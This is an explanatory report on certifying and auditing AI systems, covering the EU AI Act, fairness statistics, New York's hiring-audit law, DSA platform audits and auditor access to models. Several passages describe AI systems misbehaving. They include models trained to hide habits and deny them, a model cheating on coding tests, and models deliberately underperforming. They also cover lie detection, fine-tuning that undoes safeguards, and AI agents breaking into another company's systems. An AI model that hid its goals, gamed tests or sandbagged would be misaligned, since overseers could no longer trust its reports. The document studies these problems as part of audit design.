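The original date for the uses in Annex III was 2 August 2026, so their providers gained 16 months. Providers of AI in regulated products gained a year. The European Parliament and Council attributed the extensions to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act too demanding, called the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thought the EU had only delayed the problem. For certification, this is a little harsh, because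 the amendment makes it easier to become a notified body. But the new dates are fixed, and the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready.

The postponement also gives vendors a reason to start selling before the new deadline. The amendment clarifies that the exemption for systems already on sale covers a type and model, not just the copies already sold. It lasts until the system's design changes significantly. A vendor that sells its first copy to a private employer in November 2027 could therefore sell identical copies for years without any conformity assessment. Few vendors leave their software unchanged for long, so the exemption may matter less for a recruitment tool than for AI inside a device. But it would still give vendors a reason to delay improvements that count as a significant change.

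### Whether certificates help buyers choose

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues make the best-known argument for AI certification in their 2021 paper *AI Certification*. They divide the information asymmetry into a selection problem and a monitoring problem, and argue that certification can reduce both. It lets buyers recognise suppliers that follow ethical principles, and gives suppliers a reason to follow them because they can prove it. Regular checks then give some assurance that suppliers continue to do so.

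A certificate can distinguish good suppliers from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less to get. Suppose employers will pay a vendor €50,000 more in total for a certified recruitment tool, and the audit costs €20,000. A vendor whose tool already meets the standard gains €30,000 by applying. A vendor with a poor tool would also have to spend €100,000 on repairs. It would lose €70,000 by applying, so it does not apply, and employers can tell the two vendors apart. But if the second vendor can pass by spending €10,000 on better paperwork instead of repairs, it gains €20,000 and applies too, so employers can no longer use the certificate to tell them apart.

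Cihon and colleagues anticipated this problem and identified two common failures, in which an organisation displays a certificate without changing its practice, or changes its practice without achieving the programme's goal. The recruitment firm in the earlier example is a case of the second. They recommended that schemes emphasise criteria that will remain useful as the technology changes, such as ethics training for developers, and revise the technical criteria as needed. This would keep a scheme current, but a buyer learns even less about a product from its developers' training than from the firm's testing procedures.

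More fundamentally, people disagree about what makes a system good. The tool that ranked benefit claimants would pass a standard that required equal hit rates for single parents and other claimants, but fail one that required equal rates of fruitless investigation. More precise measurement would not settle which standard is right. A committee that chooses between them decides which harm counts, and its members are unelected technical experts.

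Wider membership makes such committees more legitimate, up to a point. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. But committee work takes years, and large companies can spare staff for it more easily than groups that represent benefit claimants can. A committee could avoid choosing a measure by letting each company pick its own, but then two certified tools might have passed different tests. Requiring certifiers to publish results on several measures would be better, because a welfare office could then apply its own country's law and priorities.

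Cost is a problem mainly for small firms. If certification costs €100,000, a vendor with 2,000 customers can recover it by charging each one €50, while a vendor with 20 customers has to charge €5,000. Whether a product is certified could then depend more on the company's size than on the product's quality. The EU has tried to limit this effect by letting small and medium-sized companies use a simplified form for the technical file, which notified bodies must accept, and meet some quality management requirements in a simpler way. These measures reduce paperwork, but the firms still have to test their systems. Notified bodies' costs could also rise, because the Act requires them to employ specialists, and Team-NB has asked officials to consider compensation.

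Finally, buyers may read too much into a mark. The German testing company TÜV SÜD offers a voluntary certificate for manufacturers that want an early check of their AI products against the AI Act. According to its announcement on PresseBox, the certificate does not replace the EU declaration of conformity or entitle the manufacturer to use the CE mark. A hospital or employer that sees only the badge of a well-known testing company could easily take it for legal approval. Buyers may also misread the CE mark, which looks like an official verdict even when the provider has assessed itself. Certifiers and providers could prevent much of this confusion by printing the standard, the version of the system and the name of whoever checked it beside each mark.

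## What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

A certificate gives only a verdict, while an auditor can also publish the evidence for it. But auditors can use only the evidence that the company, the law or the system's users make available. An auditor who tests a hiring tool from outside, for example, will learn different things from one who can inspect the model or interview the engineers.

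### From claim to conclusion

Suppose an employer claims that its hiring tool treats women and men equally. "Equally" is too vague to test, so the employer and auditor first agree on a criterion: the tool passes if the share of women it selects is at least 0.8 times the share of men. New York City's hiring law uses a similar comparison. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record the question, the measure and the pass mark before they see any results. Otherwise an auditor might adjust the pass mark to suit the findings.

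The auditor then draws a random sample of 200 women and 200 men from last year's applicants and looks up the tool's decisions. It selected 60 of the women (30 percent) and 80 of the men (40 percent), a ratio of 0.75. That ratio appears too low to pass, but another random sample would have given a somewhat different one. To allow for this, statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/60 − 1/200 + 1/80 − 1/200), or about 0.138. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives an approximate 95 percent interval of 0.57 to 0.98.

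The whole interval is below 1, so the tool probably does select women at a lower rate. But the true ratio could be above or below 0.8, so the auditor can't say whether the tool passes. If the rates stayed at 30 and 40 percent, the auditor would need about 3,500 women and 3,500 men to bring the upper end of the interval below 0.8.

A small sample can even mislead an auditor about which group a model disadvantages. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts whether people released from prison in the US state of Georgia will reoffend. In one setting, the model labelled Black people as future reoffenders seven percentage points more often than White people. Yet in more than 10 percent of samples of 1,000 people, and a quarter of samples of 500, it appeared to label White people as future reoffenders more often.

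The last step is the report, which Brundage and colleagues want to list anything the auditor left out and why, including any access the company refused. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records the company's objections. In this example, the auditor should report that the tool appears to select women less often, but that the sample is too small to show whether it meets the criterion.

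### Why one tool can pass and fail

For the tool that ranked benefit claimants, the verdict depended on which fairness measure the auditor chose, and a larger sample would not have changed that. The best-known dispute of this kind is over COMPAS, software that American courts have used to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled Black people as high-risk much more often than White people. The developer's researchers replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever a person's skin colour, a property called calibration. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) describes both findings, which do not contradict each other.

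An invented example shows how both can be true.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 (75% of flags) | 120 (75% of flags) |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders flagged | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

Flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool catches 60 percent of the people who reoffend in each. But it wrongly flags non-reoffenders four times as often in group A. More people in group A reoffend, so the tool flags more people there and makes more mistakes among a smaller number of non-reoffenders. The designer could raise the share of non-reoffenders flagged in group B to 20 percent by flagging another 120 of them, but then only 43 percent of the flags in group B would be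 correct.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that a risk score cannot be calibrated and also balance both kinds of error between two groups, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict, but a designer can balance the errors by giving up calibration.

Official records can also mislead because they show who was arrested again rather than who committed another crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still be unfair.

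### Documents, behaviour and effects

*Auditing algorithms* (2022), by the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, distinguishes governance audits of policies and paperwork, empirical audits of inputs and outputs, and technical audits of code, data and methods. It notes that testing outputs can reveal a problem but generally not its cause. The empirical category includes both how a system behaves in a test and what happens to people once an office uses it, and the two can be quite different.

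Checking documents and procedures is often cheap and can uncover serious failings. Rotterdam told journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's benefits agency confirmed it had never audited its own model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. An auditor could have found either failing by asking for the test reports.

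Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model, found bias and revised the model. When it tried the revised version on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city eventually scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. An auditor who read only the paperwork would have correctly concluded that the city was being careful, but would have needed results from live cases to see that the model was still unfair.

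### The argument for more access

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI models could usually do little more than ask the models questions and read the answers. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this "black-box" access was not enough. They contrasted it with white-box access, which lets an auditor inspect and modify the model itself. They also introduced "outside-the-box" access, which gives an auditor information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. Three of them worked for Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from better access.

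Casper and colleagues concluded that close scrutiny requires white-box and outside-the-box access, and that auditors should always disclose what access they had. An audit report should list what the auditor saw, because a label such as "grey-box" may not be enough. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, without any view of the internals.

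### Outside observation and donated data

Some audits need no permission from the company. The Wall Street Journal created 100 automated TikTok accounts in 2021 to see what the app would recommend, and Britain's advertising regulator used simulated children to check for gambling adverts. Real users can contribute more because they see things that controlled tests may miss, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out. Users in the UK and the EU also have a legal right to a copy of their personal data.

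In Binns, Stein and colleagues' *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), 258 British Uber drivers used that right to donate records of 1.5 million trips. Under the dynamic pricing Uber introduced in 2023, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay varied separately. Drivers could no longer see the fare, but the records included it.

The records support the claim that these drivers earned less after the change. Their average pay per hour, counting time spent waiting for jobs, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation. Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25 percent, as the company had said, but its median share rose to 29 percent, and it took a larger share of higher fares.

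The records don't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. The volunteers were a tiny part of a workforce of about 100,000, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to join. The researchers also could not control how Uber kept its records. One field seemed to change meaning in February 2022, so they could not calculate Uber's share for the following year.

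### Black-box queries

An auditor with black-box access can choose the inputs instead of waiting for users to supply them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit of an AI system should have at least this much access, because it provides direct evidence about the system. If a chatbot gives an auditor instructions for making a poison, that proves it can do so, regardless of what is in any policy document.

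An auditor with only black-box access cannot show that a system never fails. Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 independent tests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. Over ten million uses, that rate would still allow about 10,000 failures. To lower that limit to ten failures, the auditor would need about three million tests without a failure.

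Even this bound holds only if the tests resemble real use. Three thousand polite questions in English reveal little about how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager who writes in Dutch. Three thousand rewordings of the same question provide much less evidence than three thousand independent questions. People who want to misuse a system search for inputs that break it, and random testing may miss those inputs.

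Companies can also prepare for the test. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting recognisable items among the questions so that the auditor can check whether a model was trained on the test.

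### Inside the model

White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. The auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use the results to look for an input that makes the system fail. The auditor can also train the model a little further. Developers train models not to reveal dangerous knowledge, but training on a small number of harmful examples can make a model reveal it again. White-box access can therefore provide evidence that a model still has an ability it does not show in normal use.

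Casper and colleagues hope that access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a flaw is absent. Their example is a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. By asking questions, an auditor can only collect answers that look biased or unbiased. But if a search of the model's internal activity showed that it contained no information about whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for such searches are imperfect.

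In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much internal access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the auditors' size, how much of the model they could see and how many queries they could make.

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. With a large enough auditor, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Internal access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points, which makes sense because the difference is calculated from outputs the auditor can already see.

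In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it made. It did better when it could also see the model's raw scores and internal layers. So an auditor may measure a fairness gap accurately from a company's answers and still not notice that some of them are fake.

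The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues measured success on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 example conversations and access only to the text, the auditor's detector scored 0.90. With 100 examples and access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 examples and that layer, it scored 0.98. Access to more layers added almost nothing. But the detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An auditor who uses such a detector therefore can't claim that a model is honest in general.

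Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) obtained less favourable results for white-box access in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden habits, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its habit. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. This rose to 58.0 percent with the best tool, a black-box one in which a second AI wrote many varied passages for the model to continue. White-box tools helped with some models but never matched the best black-box ones. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered success to 22.3 percent, partly because models confessed to faults they didn't have.

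This weakens the case that deeper access produces better audits, but it does not refute Casper and colleagues. The winning tool bypassed the chat format, which a chatbot's ordinary users usually cannot do. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, and it often failed to use what it saw. In one case, the internal evidence pointed to programming contests, a direct clue to the audited model's habit of cheating on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Internal access is useful mainly to auditors who can interpret what they find. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

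Even an auditor with full white-box access cannot tell from the model alone how it affects people. The model contains no information about whether caseworkers overrule it or how many benefits an office has wrongly stopped.

### Training data, records and staff

An auditor with access to a developer's records and staff can learn why a system has a flaw and whether the company kept its promises. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They could not have traced its source by questioning the finished models. Internal test results also show which problems the company knew about and what it did about them. In the EU, developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give evaluation teams training data and past test results where appropriate, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous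 Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains.

Records of past decisions can be enough for a legal case. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the tax authority's childcare benefits algorithm using only tables that compared the algorithm's decisions with the true outcomes for different groups. It did not query the model or see the data the model used. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government.

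Development records and interviews cannot establish how a system behaves now. Staff may have recorded what they intended to do rather than what they did, or the company may have changed the system since. An auditor therefore still needs to test the system, and a company can make this difficult even when it lets auditors in. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. They also report that OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report.

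### The case against deeper access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about granting access. A competitor who obtained a model's parameters would get for free what the company spent enormous sums to develop, and a criminal could remove the model's safeguards. Training data and case files may contain personal information about people who never agreed to an audit. Even black-box access has some risk, because outsiders have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to build cheaper imitations of a model.

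In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this unsubstantiated. Later experiments by Goyal and colleagues partly support Google. Testing outputs worked well for fairness gaps but failed completely when the developer faked its yes-or-no answers.

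Several arrangements can reduce the risks without keeping auditors out:

- The company can run the auditor's analyses on its own servers, so that the auditor gets the results but cannot copy the model. Auditors can first develop their methods on a mock version.
- Auditors can work in a secure room at the company. International nuclear inspectors already work on site at the facilities they check.
- Contracts can impose confidentiality, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.
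- The company can limit the time and the number of queries. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives the example of Apollo Research, which had limited access to the hidden reasoning of two OpenAI models.

These protections have drawbacks. With a limit of 3,000 queries, an auditor who finds no failures still cannot show that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent. Remote access also needs someone to settle disputes, because an auditor could reconstruct parts of a model from some results that look harmless, and a company could use that risk as an excuse to refuse reasonable requests.

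For personal data, publishing totals may work better than removing data from individual records. Zaccour and colleagues hid each person's contribution by adding random noise to tables of a model's correct and incorrect predictions. The fairness measures stayed reliable under strong protection with more than 5,000 people, but needed weaker protection with 1,000. When an auditor instead had to run the model on individual records, a single important missing column could make the results misleading. With totals, though, the auditor must know in advance which groups to compare. If the auditor later suspects that the problem concerns older women, separate tables for age and sex can't show whether it does.

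Auditors need confidentiality too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current practice neglects this need. If the company can read the test questions, it can prepare for the next audit, and questions about biological weapons may be dangerous to reveal.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor and a company could bargain, with the company offering more data or computing power instead of internal access. For a fairness audit, this could be a good deal for both. But if the auditor sees only yes-or-no answers and needs to know whether they are genuine, no number of extra queries would help. The auditor should therefore decide what the audit needs to find out before negotiating over access.

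## What happened when audits became compulsory

A company can avoid arguments over access by not commissioning an audit. Two laws have removed that option, at least in principle. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

### New York's hiring law

New York City adopted Local Law 144 in late 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays. The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year.

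The auditor reports an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates ten business days before it uses the tool. A candidate can ask for a different assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it.

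The law sets no minimum ratio. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is conventionally a reason to investigate possible discrimination. An employer whose tool scores 0.4 still complies with Local Law 144 if it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other laws. The city expected publication to lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools, and employers to press vendors for fairer ones.

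The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. Under DCWP's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers might use the same software to score applicants. One gives the score half the weight in its decision, and the interview and references a quarter each. The other weights all three equally. Only the first needs an audit, and applicants can't tell which employer that is. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* objected while the rules were being drafted that the definition was too narrow.

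### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices in autumn 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up largely of companies that recruit Cornell graduates. They checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

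They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 posted an audit and 12 posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample posted both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer for which the students found no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might have made the report so hard to find that the students missed it. Some may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the rest should have. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

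One employer wrote that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The law changed that employer's practice but may not have helped applicants, because human recruiters can be biased too, and no law requires employers to publish their selection rates.

The earlier study took place only four months after enforcement began, but the number of public audits stayed low afterwards. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers and vendors had made public, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports.

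### Why the published results look so good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. These reports may not be representative, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, another employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

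Wright and colleagues caution that this does not prove selective publication. Still, employers have a strong motive for it. Posting a low ratio gives evidence to federal investigators and to rejected applicants who might sue, while posting nothing risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination case could cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer not to publish.

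Even honest reports can omit problems. Auditors may exclude any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, because ratios based on a few people are unreliable. As a result, a fifth of the ratios were missing, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

Employers that use the same vendor's tool may also pool their data, which can conceal a bad result at one of them. Suppose an employer selects 20 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.5. The other employers in the pool select 360 of 900 women and 360 of 900 men. The pooled rates are 38 percent for women and 40 percent for men, so the published ratio is 0.95.

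The law was supposed to inform job applicants, but they got little from it. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period, according to a local news story, Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

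Few applicants would have known that they had anything to complain about, and some complaints may never have reached DCWP. When the state auditors tested the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools failed to reach the department, as the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

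DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose consultancy sells such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for its reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

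Neither number shows how common violations are in the city, because the 32 names came from lists of employers that had published audits. Those lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, left out employers that had posted nothing, which are the most likely to be breaking the law.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), DCWP's commissioner at the time, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources to make up for this. Wright and colleagues thought that DCWP had no power to investigate without a complaint, but the state auditors found that it had the power and rarely used it.

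In its reply, DCWP maintained that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This defence is weak because most test callers could not reach the department, and it had checked only employers with published audits. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from technical experts and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. It said only that it might review some of the potential violations that the state auditors had identified.

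### What has changed since the state's audit

DCWP has since gained more money, more staff, a research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly a senior official at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws.

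There are few signs yet of what this means for Local Law 144. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's web page on the law, now lists the three failures that people can report and links to a complaint form. In August 2026 the page still carried a note that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) includes plans for new rules on tow trucks, pedicabs and self-storage, but none on hiring tools. The agenda does not list every rule DCWP proposes, since the department has also proposed a rule on AI chatbots that was not in it.

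In *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the city council has ordered a study of how these tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within DCWP to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. None of these measures changes which tools need an audit or sets a pass mark, so even with vigorous enforcement, the second employer in the example above could still skip the audit.

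### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The DSA avoids null compliance because the European Commission names the companies it covers. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. If Instagram failed to publish an audit, the public would already know that one was required.

Article 37 of the DSA requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must judge "with a reasonable level of assurance" whether the company meets its DSA obligations, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains. In accounting, that phrase means a high degree of confidence but not certainty. The obligations cover the recommender systems that choose what users see, the advertising systems, and the company's own assessment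 of the "systemic risks" its service creates.

Unlike a New York bias audit, a DSA audit ends in a verdict. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists the law's three options: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Unless the verdict is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a study of the law's effects on advertising, the company must then act on the recommendations, but Article 37 lets it reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures.

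The first audit reports on the major social media platforms came out in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Outsiders can read only the non-confidential versions, and Pinterest published its report with redactions.

### How far an auditor can trust the company's account

Auditors of large platforms cannot examine everything, so they must decide how far to trust the company's own controls. The draft of the EU's detailed audit rules, discussed in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), required them to consider three risks. Inherent risk is the chance of a breach if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

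Financial auditors often multiply the three. Suppose the inherent risk is 40 percent, the controls miss a quarter of breaches, and the auditor's tests miss a fifth of those. The chance of an undetected breach is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 2 percent. But if the controls exist only on paper and catch nothing, the chance is 0.4 × 1 × 0.2, or 8 percent, while the auditor still believes it is 2 percent. The company designs the controls and keeps the records of them, so its own account can most easily mislead an auditor about the controls.

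*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined the first audit reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including their coverage of recommender systems. The DSA requires these platforms to offer at least one feed not based on profiling. An auditor could check this by reading the company's documentation or watching an engineer demonstrate the setting. A stronger test would be to create accounts with very different viewing histories, turn profiling off and compare the feeds. If the feeds still reflected each account's history, the setting would not work. *Beyond the Checkbox* recommends auditing the algorithms themselves to strengthen compliance with the DSA.

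*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) argues for sampling and legal analysis of content. Suppose a platform reports that its moderators decide 95 percent of user complaints correctly. An auditor can test that figure by rechecking a sample of those complaints, but this won't reveal illegal posts that nobody reported. To estimate how many there are, the auditor would need lawyers to assess a random sample of all posts.

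The DSA's obligation on systemic risk is the vaguest, because the law gives no measure of how much risk is too much. *Auditing Recommender Systems* proposed building the audit around specific risk scenarios. For example, an auditor could use test accounts to check whether a 14-year-old who lingers on dieting videos soon sees more videos about extreme weight loss. Someone would still have to decide what share of such videos is acceptable.

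### What a better law could fix

The easiest fault to fix is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. New York could require audits of any tool that scores, ranks or filters applicants, however much weight the employer gives the result. An employer that claimed an exemption would have to file a signed statement of its reasons. Wright and colleagues could then have told which of the 253 employers advertising New York jobs without a posted audit had no tool, which claimed an exemption and which were in breach. A wider definition would cover some trivial software, but a short form for low-risk tools could limit the burden.

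The city could also publish all audits in one place. Employers currently post their own, so officials can't easily see whose audit is out of date. A central list would also make it obvious when an employer withdrew a report.

Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's training data or internal systems. Wright and colleagues point out that a city can regulate local employers but not software companies based elsewhere. The city could forbid employers to use a tool whose vendor refuses to cooperate with the auditor, but a small employer has little power to make a large vendor cooperate. A state or national law could require the vendor itself to cooperate.

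A pass mark would be easy to write into law, but employers whose tools failed would have even more reason to hide the audit. Others might look for ways to improve the figure without improving the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the current rules let employers exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as they disclose the exclusion. Small employers would often have too few applicants to show whether their tools had passed. It would be better to require any employer with a ratio below 0.8 to explain the gap and look for a fairer method.

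Lawmakers could also encourage publication by waiving some penalties for employers that post an audit and promptly fix any problem it reveals. No federal agency has offered such a safe harbour for audits under local laws. Employers would have less to fear from publishing a low ratio. The protection should not extend to claims by applicants whom the tool had already harmed, who might otherwise find it harder to get compensation.

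Legislation alone cannot produce good enforcement. New York's department had enforcement powers but rarely used them. If it caught 1 percent of offenders each year and fined each one caught $547,500, the average offender could expect to pay $5,475 a year. Any employer whose audit cost more than that would save money by ignoring the law. Raising the fine would help, and so would inspecting a random sample of employers, including those that had posted nothing. Inspections require staff and money, which a city council has to provide every year.

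The criteria will take longest to settle. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that New York's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Lawmakers can ask experts to write a standard, but sometimes there is no reliable method to standardise. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* reports that researchers in Britain found they could not effectively audit tools for detecting child-abuse images in encrypted messages.

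### The case for starting anyway

Supporters of compulsory audits can reply that nobody will develop good methods until audits are required. A legal duty creates paying clients, and auditors learn from the work. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* describes the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act as laying the foundations of an algorithmic auditing industry. Wright and colleagues credit New York's law with creating a market for audits and a place to experiment with techniques.

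There is some evidence that people learned from the audits. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits made under Local Law 144, built software to automate the required tests and published advice for other cities and states. They found problems with the reliability of the data, the groups that audits include and the impact ratio itself. The published reports also made outside criticism possible, because the state auditors needed them to compare their findings with the city's.

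But auditors can also learn to do only what the law requires. The auditing firm where Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work already had a broader method for testing bias and adapted it to New York's narrower requirements. This makes business sense, since an employer that needs only a table of ratios has little reason to pay for more. If other auditors do the same, the minimum audit will become cheaper with experience but no more informative.

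The record is also more useful in Europe than in New York. Because the DSA covers named companies every year, researchers can compare one year's report on TikTok with the next and see whether the company followed the auditor's recommendations. New York's archive contains only the reports that employers chose to publish, so a rise in the average ratio could mean that the tools became fairer or that more employers hid bad results.

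## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

A New York bias audit covers one hiring tool, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a frontier developer's whole company. An audit of a single model could miss most of the danger even if every result were correct, because frontier developers run many models at once, including unreleased ones that they use for their own work. Thieves might also steal a model, or managers might release one before their safety staff have finished testing it.

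### What a test of one model misses

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. Suppose an auditor tests a developer's public chatbot and finds that it reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. Meanwhile, the developer's researchers write code with a stronger, unreleased model that has fewer restrictions and can reach the company's servers. The auditor's finding is correct for the chatbot, but applying it to the whole company would be an abstraction error.

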